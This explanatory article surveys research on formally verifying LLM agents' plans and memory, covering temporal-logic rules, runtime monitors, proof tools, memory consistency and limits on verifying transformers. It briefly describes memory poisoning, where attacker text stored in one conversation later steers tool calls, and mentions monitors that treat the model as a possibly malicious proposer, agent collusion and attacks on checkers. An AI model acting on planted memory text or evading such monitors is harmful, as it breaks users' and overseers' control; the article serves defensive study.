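# Verified Planning and Memory Consistency Guarantees in LLM Agents

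## What is an LLM agent's plan, what is its memory, and what would a proof about them say?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The actions are tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as a database query, a payment or an email. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that outlasts one conversation. Verified planning is the attempt to prove, before an agent acts, that its chosen steps obey stated rules. Work on memory consistency guarantees attempts to prove that the store's contents stay ordered, current, free of contradiction and guarded against untrusted content. Both draw on formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. Most of this work on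 agents dates from 2025 and 2026, though many of the ideas behind it are decades older.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's agent, "Cancel my reservation RES123." The program around the model passes it the request, the airline's policy and a list of tools. The model outputs a tool call to look up the reservation. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model might then call a tool to check whether the passenger has already flown any of the flights, then another to calculate how many hours ago the customer booked, and then a third to cancel the reservation. Before the conversation ends, the agent writes a note to memory, for example that this customer prefers refunds to vouchers. A conversation next month can start from that note.

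He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use this cancellation task (minus the memory note) to explain their system for checking agents' plans before they run. They define the *trace* of a run as the list of its tool calls, each with its inputs and its result:

⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

Here a₁ is the first tool, x₁ its inputs and r₁ the result it returned.

A *plan* is what the agent commits to before it acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines it as a finite sequence of actions. That is too rigid for a cancellation, where the right step depends on what the lookup returns, so He and colleagues allow branches, such as "if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, cancel; otherwise refuse." One branching plan covers many possible traces. A run produces one of them, or a different trace if the model departs from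 the plan. Many agents pick each step as they go without writing a plan, so only the trace can be checked.

Persistent memory makes an agent harder to reason about because the agent no longer starts each task from a clean state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent resets after each task, a designer can mostly reason about one episode at a time, and the agent is well behaved if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. That reasoning fails when notes persist, because text that an attacker plants in one conversation can stay in the store and affect a tool call long after the attacker has gone.

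### Writing a rule down

The simplest rules concern a single tool call. A *precondition* is what must be true before the call, and a *postcondition* is what the tool guarantees afterwards. In an example from He and colleagues, a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation number.

Other rules span several calls. Take this one: before cancelling a reservation, check that the passenger has not flown any of its flights. The cancellation tool in He and colleagues' example does not enforce it; call the tool and it cancels. So a run can give the customer exactly what the customer asked for and still break the airline's policy. To catch that by machine, somebody has to write the policy as a *specification*, a rule in a formal language that a program can evaluate. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to the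 study of programs in 1977 and which adds operators for order in time to ordinary logic. In LTL the rule becomes:

¬cancel(r) W clear(r)

Here r stands for any one reservation. cancel(r) is true at a step where the agent calls the cancellation tool on r, and clear(r) is true at a step where the flown-status check on r comes back clean. ¬ means "not". W means "weak until", which requires the left side to hold at every step until the right side becomes true, or for the whole run if it never does. The whole formula means that the agent must not cancel r until a check of r comes back clean.

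The r matters, as a rule of the same form for business travel shows. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) forbids booking until the agent has checked the distance, and tracks each route separately. Otherwise, a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would allow a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

The airline's rule needs the weak "until", W, because the strong "until", U, would require a flown-status check in every run, including the ones where the customer only wants a window seat. The reference page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines p W q as (G p) ∨ (p U q), where G means "at every step from here on", ∨ means "or", and p U q requires q to happen eventually.

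One can also write the rule looking backwards:

G (cancel(r) → once clear(r))

At every step, if the agent cancels r, a clean check of r has already happened. The arrow means "implies", and "once" means "at some point up to now". "Once" is one of the past-time operators in *Reelay* (2026), a framework for monitoring systems as they run. This form suits monitoring an agent live because the monitor needs only the record so far. The "Before" rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has the same structure. If the agent calls one tool now, it must have called another earlier, with matching data.

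Both formulas accept a clean check from any earlier point in the run, so a trace still satisfies the rule if the passenger boards a plane between the check and the cancellation. This is correct behavior for the logic. To reject such a trace, the airline would need to write a stricter rule.

### Safety and liveness

The cancellation rule is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every customer with a right to a refund gets one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the difference formally. When an execution violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the violation. With a liveness property, any finite execution can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. The paper also proves that every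 property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

An agent can satisfy "never cancel before checking" by doing nothing, so requiring useful work also takes an "eventually" rule (F in the notation), which is harder to enforce. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) note in *AgentLTL* that a program watching a run cannot refute an "eventually" rule until the run ends, so their system leaves such rules for scoring afterwards. Anand and colleagues instead treat "finish" as an action that the agent must request, and block it while a duty is outstanding. The refund rule then becomes "never stop while a refund is due", which a monitor can enforce, although an agent that never tries to stop can still avoid issuing the refund.

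### Proofs, tests and what a proof rests on

A test runs the agent on some examples. The airline benchmark by He and colleagues has 50 tasks, and an agent that passes all 50 may still fail on the next customer. A proof covers every run that its assumptions allow, including runs nobody thought of. Agent researchers use several methods, which differ in how much they cover and how much human labour they take.

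*Model checking* searches all reachable states of a finite model of the system and, if it finds a violation, returns the sequence of steps that leads there. Its results apply only to that model. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) used the model checker TLC on a shared memory with two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. A model of that size is enough to exhibit a failure, but if TLC had found none, that would not have ruled out failures with a third agent.

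An *automated program verifier* takes a program with its preconditions, postconditions and other assertions, translates the question of whether these always hold into logical formulas, and passes them to a solver. He and colleagues do this with a verifier named Dafny. Given a plan that looks up the reservation, checks the 24-hour limit and cancels, Dafny reports an error before the agent calls any tool, because the plan can reach the cancellation without a flown-status check. The solver can also fail to settle a formula, so a plan may be correct and still lack a proof.

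With a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Isabelle, the author supplies the proof, often with substantial automated help, and the software checks every step. This suits general theorems with no bound on size. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to check theorems about an agent's memory that hold for runs of any length.

A *runtime monitor* adds each proposed call to the trace so far, evaluates the rules, and blocks the call if a rule would fail. When the model tries to cancel RES123 too early, the call never reaches the airline's database, and the model gets an explanation and another turn. The monitor doesn't prove anything in advance about what the agent will do.

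A checker is *sound* if every plan it approves satisfies the specification, and *complete* if it approves every plan that does. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every plan is sound. A detector raises alarms instead of approving plans, so it is sound and complete if it raises an alarm exactly when the fault is present. Khan proved this for detectors of four kinds of concurrency fault in shared agent memory.

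A proof also depends on its *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. He and colleagues list some of theirs. The pre- and postconditions must describe how the tools really behave. When a plan passes a sub-question to the language model, the answer must meet a stated condition, which the system checks during the run. The plan must contain no loops. The trusted base also includes the verifier itself, the code that translates plans into its language, and the rules, which a person had to get right. If the flown-status tool reports "none flown" for a passenger who boarded this morning, the proof still succeeds, but the cancellation is wrong.

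### What people want guaranteed about memory

"Consistent memory" can mean at least four different things, and a proof of one gives very little of the others.

**Order and visibility of writes.** Khan constructs a case in which a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June from shared memory and spends several seconds composing its request. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent still books the 14th, even though no component has malfunctioned. Databases have handled such conflicts for decades with *transactions*, which are groups of reads and writes that take effect as a whole or not at all, and *isolation levels*, which are stated limits on how far transactions running at the same time may affect one another. The new difficulty is that a language model can take seconds or minutes between reading and writing, and the anomalies Khan catalogues arise in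 that gap.

**Currency.** An item can also go out of date when the facts it records change. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) counts an observation as stale at a given step if it is still in the text the model reads but a fresh read of the same source would return something different. In the paper's example, an agent reads that free shipping starts at 100, someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent tells a customer with an order of 60 that shipping is extra.

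Comparing each item with its source does not catch every error. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe an agent that fetches the newest shipping plan and the newest customer requirement, which is a cancellation, and ships the order anyway. The plan is out of date because another agent made it from the previous requirement. Detecting this requires *provenance*, a record of where a stored item came from and what its author derived it from.

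Two stored facts can contradict each other even if every write happened in the correct order. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) represents a fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, with the period during which it holds. Two facts contradict when they share a subject and predicate, differ in object, and overlap in time. For example, if Alice's medication is recorded as penicillin from March with no end date, recording it as amoxicillin for any later period creates a contradiction. The definition is precise enough for a program to apply, but it is purely formal, so the program would also report a contradiction for a patient who really does take both drugs.

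An agent that reads web pages and emails will eventually store something that an attacker wrote. People want a guarantee that such text cannot steer the agent's actions without permission. Jiang and colleagues treat a value as trusted only if the user typed it or confirmed it on screen. They say explicitly that trust concerns origin and authorization, so an account number that the user mistyped is still trusted.

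Influence is also odder to specify than the airline's cancellation rule, because you can't detect it in a single trace. Under one of Jiang and colleagues' theorems, the agent must do the same thing in two runs that have the same user inputs, random choices and confirmation screens but different untrusted text in the store.

A store can have one of these guarantees and lack the rest. A database with flawless transactions will still preserve an attacker's note, and two notes can match their sources exactly and contradict each other because the sources do. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) divides the subject differently, listing unauthorized leakage, stale propagation, persistent contradictions and loss of provenance. None of the four guarantees above settles leakage, which concerns who may read the memory.

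### The model and its surroundings

One theorem about the airline could be that this language model never outputs a cancellation before a clean flown-status check, whatever the customer writes. Another could be that no cancellation reaches the database before a clean check, whatever the model outputs. Although the two look alike to the customer, the first is about a neural network with billions of parameters, and the second is about a short program that inspects tool calls.

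Nearly all existing proofs about LLM agents are of the second kind. The monitor by He and colleagues checks each call whether or not the model follows its plan. The theorems by Jiang and colleagues hold for arbitrary agent strategies, so the guarantee stands even if the model on the protected side of the memory is confused or malicious. Replacing the model does not invalidate the proof, which is a large practical advantage when models change every few months.

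Software around the model can stop a bad action, but it cannot supply the judgement to pick a good one. For example, a monitor cannot make the model understand that the customer wanted to change the date, not cancel. This limitation affects "eventually" rules most, because the model usually has to take the required step itself.

The two sorts of theorem can also overlap, because a proof about the model's surroundings can depend on an assumption about the model. Khan's results concern shared memory and the programs that manage it, but their trusted base includes the assumption that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Ordinary language models sample their outputs at random. Khan says that the full results apply to systems that record and replay the model's outputs, and that only a weaker check applies to other systems.

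## Who has proposed this research, and what do they ask for?

Nobody has yet proposed a single research programme that covers both verified planning and memory consistency. Formal methods researchers ask for proofs about what an agent does, and computer architecture and database researchers ask for guarantees about what it stores. Both groups ask for less than proponents of the broader Guaranteed Safe AI programme, who want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world.

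### Proofs about what the agent does

In *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) make the general case for combining language models with formal methods so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. They argue that language models produce plausible falsehoods and can answer the same question differently each time, so nobody should rely on them alone for critical work. Letting a model look things up in documents improves its facts but not its reasoning. Formal methods are rigorous, but they need expert labour and often fail to scale.

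In their worked example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to write a formal model of a car's door and key from an English description. The first version allowed the owner to leave the key in a locked car. A model checker called PAT found the sequence of steps that ends with the key locked inside. GPT-4o used that sequence to correct the mistake, so that the owner can leave the key only while the door is open, and the new version passed the check. Much of their case that the programme is feasible is that language models can do the tedious formalization that keeps formal methods out of everyday software, while a checker catches the errors, as happened here. The argument is reasonable, but the example is tiny, and PAT could catch the mistake only because someone had specified that the key must never end up locked inside.

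For agents, they sketch a pipeline in which a language model translates the user's request into formal requirements. A model checker, a theorem prover and a solver then check the requirements and the proposed action, other modules test the action and monitor it as it runs, and the output is a "verified action". They want to verify a very broad property, that the action meets the user's requirements. But if the language model mistranslates the request, all the later checks verify the wrong thing. They ask for less when it comes to the language model itself, and suggest monitoring it at run time as the long-term solution.

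*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, makes a narrower proposal, which is to treat the plan as a program over typed actions and check rules such as "no external email without approval". The checker allows for anything the language model might propose at each step and searches all the possibilities for a bad outcome, so the proof needs no facts about the model, which remains an "untrusted proposer". The drawback is that the number of possibilities grows very quickly in long tasks.

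Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, would check the agent's conversation instead of its tool calls. A verifying agent questions the language-model agent, or observes it talking to a person, and translates each assertion into logic. It then combines the rules of the dialogue (Σ_P), the assertions (Σ_D) and the properties that the agent should have (Σ_V), and looks for a contradiction. The conversation passes if there is none:

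Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

Here ⊬ means "does not entail" and ⊥ is a contradiction. Suppose the agent asserts that p implies q, and later that q implies r. If the required properties forbid r from following from p, the check fails. Nieves and colleagues think this check is feasible because argumentation researchers already have formal models of dialogue, with explicit moves and commitments. They list translating noisy LLM output into these formal models as an open challenge. A failed check also does not prove that the agent is at fault, since the required properties may be too strict.

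### Ten open problems in planning

The most detailed agenda comes from Dantas and colleagues, who searched six databases in May 2026 and drew ten open problems from the 38 studies they kept:

1. **Translation.** Turning a requirement in ordinary language into a formula that means the same thing.
2. **Long plans.** Verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and software engineering tasks can take more than 100.
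3. **The "verifier tax".** Blocking unsafe actions does not reliably lead to tasks that the agent completes safely.
4. **Dynamic plans.** Static checkers need a fixed graph of the workflow, but most deployed agents decide what to do as they go.
5. **Several agents.** Checking each agent alone misses collusion and cascading failures.
6. **Probability.** Language models are random, but most specifications cannot express "with probability below 1%".
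7. **Replanning.** After blocking an action, existing systems can at best substitute one compliant action, not a new stretch of plan.
8. **Supply of specifications.** There are far more places to deploy agents than experts to write rules for them.
9. **Attacks on the checker.** Researchers have not systematically attacked whole verification pipelines to see what breaks.
10. **Evaluation.** No benchmark jointly measures how many rules a system can express, how much delay it adds and how often the agent succeeds safely.

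They give the highest priority to translation, long plans, and the verifier tax together with replanning.

Translation into formal language comes first because every other guarantee depends on it. In one benchmark they cite, GPT-4o wrote planning problems in a standard formal language, getting the syntax right 96.1% of the time and the meaning right 24.8% of the time. A 2024 model's score is weak evidence about current models, but a better model doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Checking a translation by machine requires a correct formal version to compare it with, and in a new domain the only formal version is the translation being checked.

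One remedy they suggest is to generate two candidate translations and have a model checker search for a behaviour that satisfies one and violates the other. Suppose one candidate for the airline's rule used the weak "until" and the other the strong one. The model checker could return the run in which the customer only wants a window seat. Anyone who looks at that run can tell which formula the airline meant, without knowing any temporal logic. (The suggestion by Dantas and colleagues is to feed the discrepancy back to the language model, which may or may not know what the airline meant.)

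Long plans are hard to check because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Dantas and colleagues put the number of options at each step at about 100,000, the size of a model's vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic for most purposes, because a checker that reasons about tool calls can ignore the many wordings that lead to the same call. They also report that AgentProof, a static checker, handles workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, so size alone is not the obstacle. AgentProof can do this because someone fixed the graph in advance.

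They suggest verifying only the dangerous stretches of a plan, such as payments and deletions, or dividing the plan into segments, each with its own precondition and postcondition. In the airline example, a clean flown-status check would be the postcondition of a "look up and check" segment and the precondition of a "cancel" segment. If each segment's postcondition implies the next segment's precondition, the small proofs combine into a proof about the whole plan. None of the 38 studies has done this for segments that an agent generates as it runs.

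Verification is harder with several agents. For one agent, standard algorithms can check properties in a common branching-time logic (CTL) in time polynomial in the size of the model. For concurrent agents, the same problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Checking what a group of agents can jointly force to happen is harder still. If the agents cannot see each other's internal state but remember everything they have observed, this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. It is still possible to prove properties of particular small systems.

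### How good is the evidence about planning?

Dantas and colleagues also grade the evidence for nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating how close a reported figure is likely to be to what more and larger studies would find. "High" means the figure is very probably close, "Moderate" that it is probably close but could be well off, "Low" that it may be well off, and "Very Low" that it is likely to be well off. A claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four faults: weaknesses in the studies, disagreement between them, a setting too narrow to generalize from, and too little data.

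Seven of the nine claims are graded Very Low, two Moderate and none High. One of the Very Low claims, that static checking finds structural defects in under a second, rests on a single study of 18 workflows. A Very Low grade means that nobody should plan around the number, not that anyone has refuted the claim. The grades apply to measurements, not theorems. A valid soundness proof does not need replication, but the claim that its assumptions hold in practice does need evidence.

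The Moderate claims are not very encouraging either. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The other is that language models write syntactically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time, though those formulas may still have the wrong meaning.

Even these grades may be too high. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, and Dantas and colleagues suggest that readers who prefer that rule lower each rating by one level. But Low is two levels below High, so the rule would put all nine claims at Very Low.

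The selection of studies is also shaky, as the review reports. One person chose them. When three of its authors later screened 37 records from a repeated search, they mostly agreed with one another, but they found 11 eligible studies that the review had missed. They also unanimously rejected three translation papers that the review includes, which provide most of the cited support for the claim about temporal-logic syntax. A different set of 38 studies might change the percentages but would not much change the ten problems.

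### Guarantees about what the agent stores

*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, March 2026) compares agent memory with shared memory in computer hardware. When one processor writes to shared memory, the others may not see the write at once, and they may see several writes in different orders. A *memory consistency model* specifies which orders are allowed. A strict one, sequential consistency, requires the result to look as if all operations had happened one at a time, in an order that respects each processor's own sequence. Hardware designers have a precise hierarchy of these models and formal techniques for checking them. Yu and colleagues wrote that agents had no equivalent, because nobody had formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory and no framework existed to detect violations.

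They divide the missing definition into two parts. *Update-time visibility and ordering* specifies when one agent's write becomes visible to the others, and in what order they may see concurrent writes. In Khan's example of the changed trip date, this part would determine whether a booking agent that reads a second after the change must see the new date. *Read-time conflict resolution* specifies what the booking agent should do if it finds both dates in the store.

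The hardware analogy supports rules about when writes become visible much better than rules for resolving conflicts. A hardware contract covers when and in what order writes appear, regardless of what the values mean. But agents' memories hold evidence, tool records and plans whose dependencies nobody has declared, and whether two items conflict often depends on their meaning. Yu and colleagues acknowledge these differences, which suggest that designers can borrow the ordering rules from hardware but will have to find conflict rules elsewhere. They also ask for two protocols, one for sharing cached results between agents and one for access to memory. The access protocol would settle, for instance, whether one agent may read or change another's long-term notes.

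Orogat and Mansour (2026) argue in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that it is not. In their example, an agent stores a project deadline of 15 March and later appends an update to 20 April. Both entries stay in the store, so a search by similarity may return the old date. When the store fills up, it discards the deadline because of its age and keeps a note about lunch preferences. They attribute these failures to the operations that memory systems inherit from databases (create, read, update and delete), because each acts on a single record, while good memory depends on how the whole store changes over time. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) adds that agents often search by meaning instead of exact conditions, and that their stores must accommodate uncertain and contradictory observations.

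Orogat and Mansour would replace the four record operations with ingestion, revision, forgetting and retrieval, and they require the store to meet six conditions:

- A query returns the latest value unless it asks for history.
- Every change obeys the store's policies and never makes a superseded value current again.
- A change to one item triggers a check of the items that depend on it.
- Revision and forgetting preserve provenance.
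- The active part of the store stays within a set size, and archived items remain recoverable.
- Each retrieval raises the importance score of what it returns, which protects that item from being forgotten.

Orogat and Mansour argue that no system built on record operations can meet all six conditions, but they call their arguments "structural claims, not theorems". One claim, that read-only retrieval cannot satisfy the last condition, is true by definition, because that condition requires reading to change the store. It is less clear that this is desirable. They themselves point out that if two customers share a store, one customer's queries would change the rankings the other sees, and so leak information.

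To argue that this is feasible, they present a prototype, MemState, which runs on an existing graph database and checks the policies before each change takes effect. But a language model chooses the topic and field for each new fact. If it files the April deadline under a new field instead of the one holding the earlier deadline, each field correctly returns its latest value, but the agent has two current deadlines.

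In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose extending database guarantees from the store to the agent's whole run. The standard guarantees for a database transaction are known by the acronym ACID. In a transfer between two bank accounts, *atomicity* means that the debit and the credit either both happen or both fail. *Consistency* means that the transfer leaves the database obeying its rules, such as a ban on negative balances. *Isolation* limits interference between simultaneous transfers, and *durability* means that a completed transfer survives a crash.

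In their version, an agent's run takes effect only if it meets the required conditions. Otherwise the system undoes the run's effects, or compensates for those that cannot be undone, such as a sent email. The steps may vary from run to run, but the outcome must satisfy the task's conditions and fit the evidence. Isolation must cover prompts, memory and tool budgets as well as data. Durability requires a record that lets someone reconstruct the run without the model's temporary context.

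A database can check a rule about balances exactly. Sun and colleagues instead estimate whether a step is valid, using error messages, a language model's review and a measure of confidence:

c = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (word fragments) in an output, and pᵢ is the probability that a small, separate language model assigns to the i-th token. For generated code, the system compares c with and without the evidence the agent gathered. If c barely changes, the code probably isn't based on that evidence, and the agent retries up to twice.

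On 104 data analysis tasks, their agent scored 74.6%, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 64.0% using the same language model, Qwen3.5. With GLM-5.2, the lead was smaller, at 77.4% to 74.2%. In one subject area, leaving failed attempts in the workspace and memory cut the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. This is decent evidence that rolling back failures helps, but it doesn't establish ACID in the database sense, because an estimate of confidence can be wrong and Sun and colleagues list machine-checkable contracts among their open problems.

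### Two agendas that grew up apart

| Proposal | Property wanted | Component | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An action meets the user's formalized requirements | Pipeline of language models and checkers | Formal methods |
| *SoK* | No choice by the model leads to a forbidden action | Plan and the software that executes it | Security |
| Nieves and colleagues | Assertions do not contradict the protocol or required properties | Conversation | Formal argumentation |
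| Dantas and colleagues | Whole plans obey temporal rules, and tasks still succeed | Plan, checker and monitor | Formal methods |
| Yu and colleagues | Writes appear in an allowed order, and readers can resolve conflicts | Shared memory | Computer architecture |
| Orogat and Mansour | Six conditions hold as the store changes | Memory store | Databases |
| Sun and colleagues | A run takes effect as a whole or not at all | Run, workspace and memory | Databases |

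The separation shows in the literature each side uses. Dantas and colleagues group their 38 studies into three traditions, formal methods, machine learning and security engineering, and complain that these rarely engage with one another. They don't list databases or computer architecture. Their comparison of what seven systems cover puts memory and personal data in the same column. Yu and colleagues cite a textbook on hardware memory consistency but no work on verifying agents' plans.

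This matters because each side assumes the other's problem is solved. A proof that a plan obeys the airline's policy depends on the agent having read the right reservation details from memory, and even a perfectly isolated transaction can commit a cancellation that the policy forbids.

Later work has begun to fill some of the gaps, mostly in memory. About three months after Yu and colleagues complained that no formal definition existed, Khan published what Ding and colleagues call the first formal consistency hierarchy for multi-agent LLM runtimes. Khan notes that two existing memory systems, MemGPT and its successor Letta, offer no explicit contract for concurrent edits. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* addresses who may read what, and *MemTX* (2026) and *MemTxn* (2026) apply transactions to memory updates. In planning, He and colleagues' Soteria, which is not among the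 38 studies, is relevant to the problem of dynamic plans because it checks a plan that the language model has written for the current request.

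## Why is it so hard to prove anything about the language model itself?

If someone proved that the airline's language model always obeys the cancellation rule, the airline would not need a monitor for it. Nobody can prove anything close to this about a model of the size that agents use, for four reasons. No method can check every possible program, the networks are far too large for today's verifiers, models generate words by random sampling, and most of what people want from a model's output has no formal statement. The theorems about all programs matter least for any particular model, and the main obstacle for the cancellation rule today is the size of the network.

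### What the general theorems rule out

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it ever cancels a reservation without a check. A checker can still decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, because that is a fact about the description.

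The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Now suppose that a perfect checker for the cancellation rule existed. Given any M and w, one could write this program and submit it to the checker:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Cancel reservation RES123 without checking it.

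The program breaks the rule if M stops on w; otherwise it never reaches step 2 and is harmless. A correct checker could therefore be used to determine whether any M stops on any w, which Turing proved no program can do. The same argument works for any other property of behaviour if step 2 is replaced with code that should get a different verdict than a program that runs forever and does nothing.

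*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) applied this kind of reasoning to AI agents that write code. A gatekeeper checks each program against two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Every entry must come with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proved that the two rulebooks cannot both be complete. For a rule such as "never open the safe", every violation has a certificate, which is the number of steps after which the safe opens, but some programs that obey the rule have none. For "every customer eventually gets an answer", some programs that obey the rule and some that break it have no certificate.

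One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. It passes every test of up to a million steps. A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem either, because any sound rulebook of n bits omits some compliant program of about n bits. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs, which is about as slow as running them.

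A checker can be unable to judge a program that a person finds easy. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a program that runs an AI system on the program's own code and loops forever if the system answers "this program terminates". A system that never makes a false claim cannot give that answer, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system has to abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for planning problems. Their definitions are strict, since one false claim makes a system unsafe, and one abstention on a problem that people can provably solve disqualifies it as artificial general intelligence.

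### How far engineers can avoid them

The usual reply is that these theorems concern arbitrary programs, which engineers don't have to accept. They can design systems to be verified and reject whatever they cannot prove. The plans in Soteria, the plan checker by He and colleagues, contain no loops, so there is no need to prove that they stop. Pérez-Acle's own results support this reply. A gatekeeper can still use a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, leaving the cases in between unclassified. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problems came from programs built to cause them rather than typical ones.

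A language model with fixed weights, fixed numerical precision and a maximum input length is a finite object that always finishes computing the next token. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to a single such model, because one could in principle test every input. Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues made this argument for AI systems in general in 2025, and answers that it gives a guarantee for only one fixed system. A system that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many others, and no algorithm can check them all. That is a good answer for self-modifying systems, but a deployed language model does not usually rewrite its own weights. When the developer replaces it, the new model is another fixed system that needs its own proof.

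A verifier can't try every input, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different conversations of 1,000 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs. So the verifier has to use the network's internal structure.

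Proving things about the language model itself can be extremely hard. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Each position in the text copies information from the single best match, instead of taking a weighted average over other positions as in a real transformer. They proved that even a basic question about such a network, whether it accepts any input, is EXPSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory exponential in the size of the problem. Deciding whether two of these networks accept the same inputs is equally hard.

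The proof works because small networks of this kind can check enormous counters. An attention step can compare each number in the input with the previous one and verify that it is exactly one higher. Bergsträßer and colleagues build on this to construct networks whose size grows only polynomially in n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 8 that is about 10⁷⁷. No real model reads inputs that long, so the theorem has little bearing on a model with a fixed maximum input length.

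Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists this result with several others and stresses that they describe the worst case. Such results do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. For example, engineers have routinely checked LTL formulas for decades, although the problem is PSPACE-complete. Bergsträßer and colleagues themselves suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters and might be easier to check.

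The engineers' reply therefore works very well for the software around the model, because people write that software and can keep it simple. It works less well for the model itself, because engineers choose the network's architecture but training determines what it computes, and developers train large models to be capable, not easy to verify. The theorems rule out a general method that is guaranteed to find a proof, or to find it quickly, but a proof about one particular model may still be possible.

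### How verifiers lose precision

Most neural network verifiers prove *local robustness*. They take one input, such as a photograph, and try to prove that no small change to it alters the network's classification. To do this they use *bound propagation*, which means calculating limits on what the first layer can output, using those to calculate limits for the second layer, and so on through the last layer.

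The crudest way to bound a network's output is to track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes x − x. This method gives a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0, because it ignores the fact that both terms are the same x. Better methods, such as the widely used CROWN, bound each quantity between two linear functions of the input, so x − x cancels. Linear functions can represent addition and multiplication by constants exactly, but they can only approximate curved functions.

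Attention is full of curved operations. For every token, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The product of one token's query with another's key gives a score s, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ)

The output is the average of the values with these weights. When the input can change, the query and the key both change, so each score multiplies uncertain quantities together. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain how the standard method handles this. If one entry q of the query lies between q_L and q_U, and one entry k of the key lies between k_L and k_U, then

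qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U

If both entries lie between −1 and 1, the right side is q − k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1 but the bound is 3. Another valid bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but equally loose at q = −1 and k = 1. Keeping both bounds for every product would make the amount of computation grow exponentially, so Liu, Zhang and Zhao combine them into one and search for the combination that gives the tightest final result.

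A single score adds up many of these products. Softmax then applies exponentials and a division to scores whose bounds are already loose, the resulting weights multiply the values, and the next layer starts from the widened ranges. After enough layers, the bounds may be wide enough to allow any answer. The verifier is still sound, but it raises false alarms about robust networks. Experiments by Liu, Zhang and Zhao suggest how much looser the bounds get with depth. Their tighter bounds made little difference in one-layer networks, but in six-layer networks they could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous method could.

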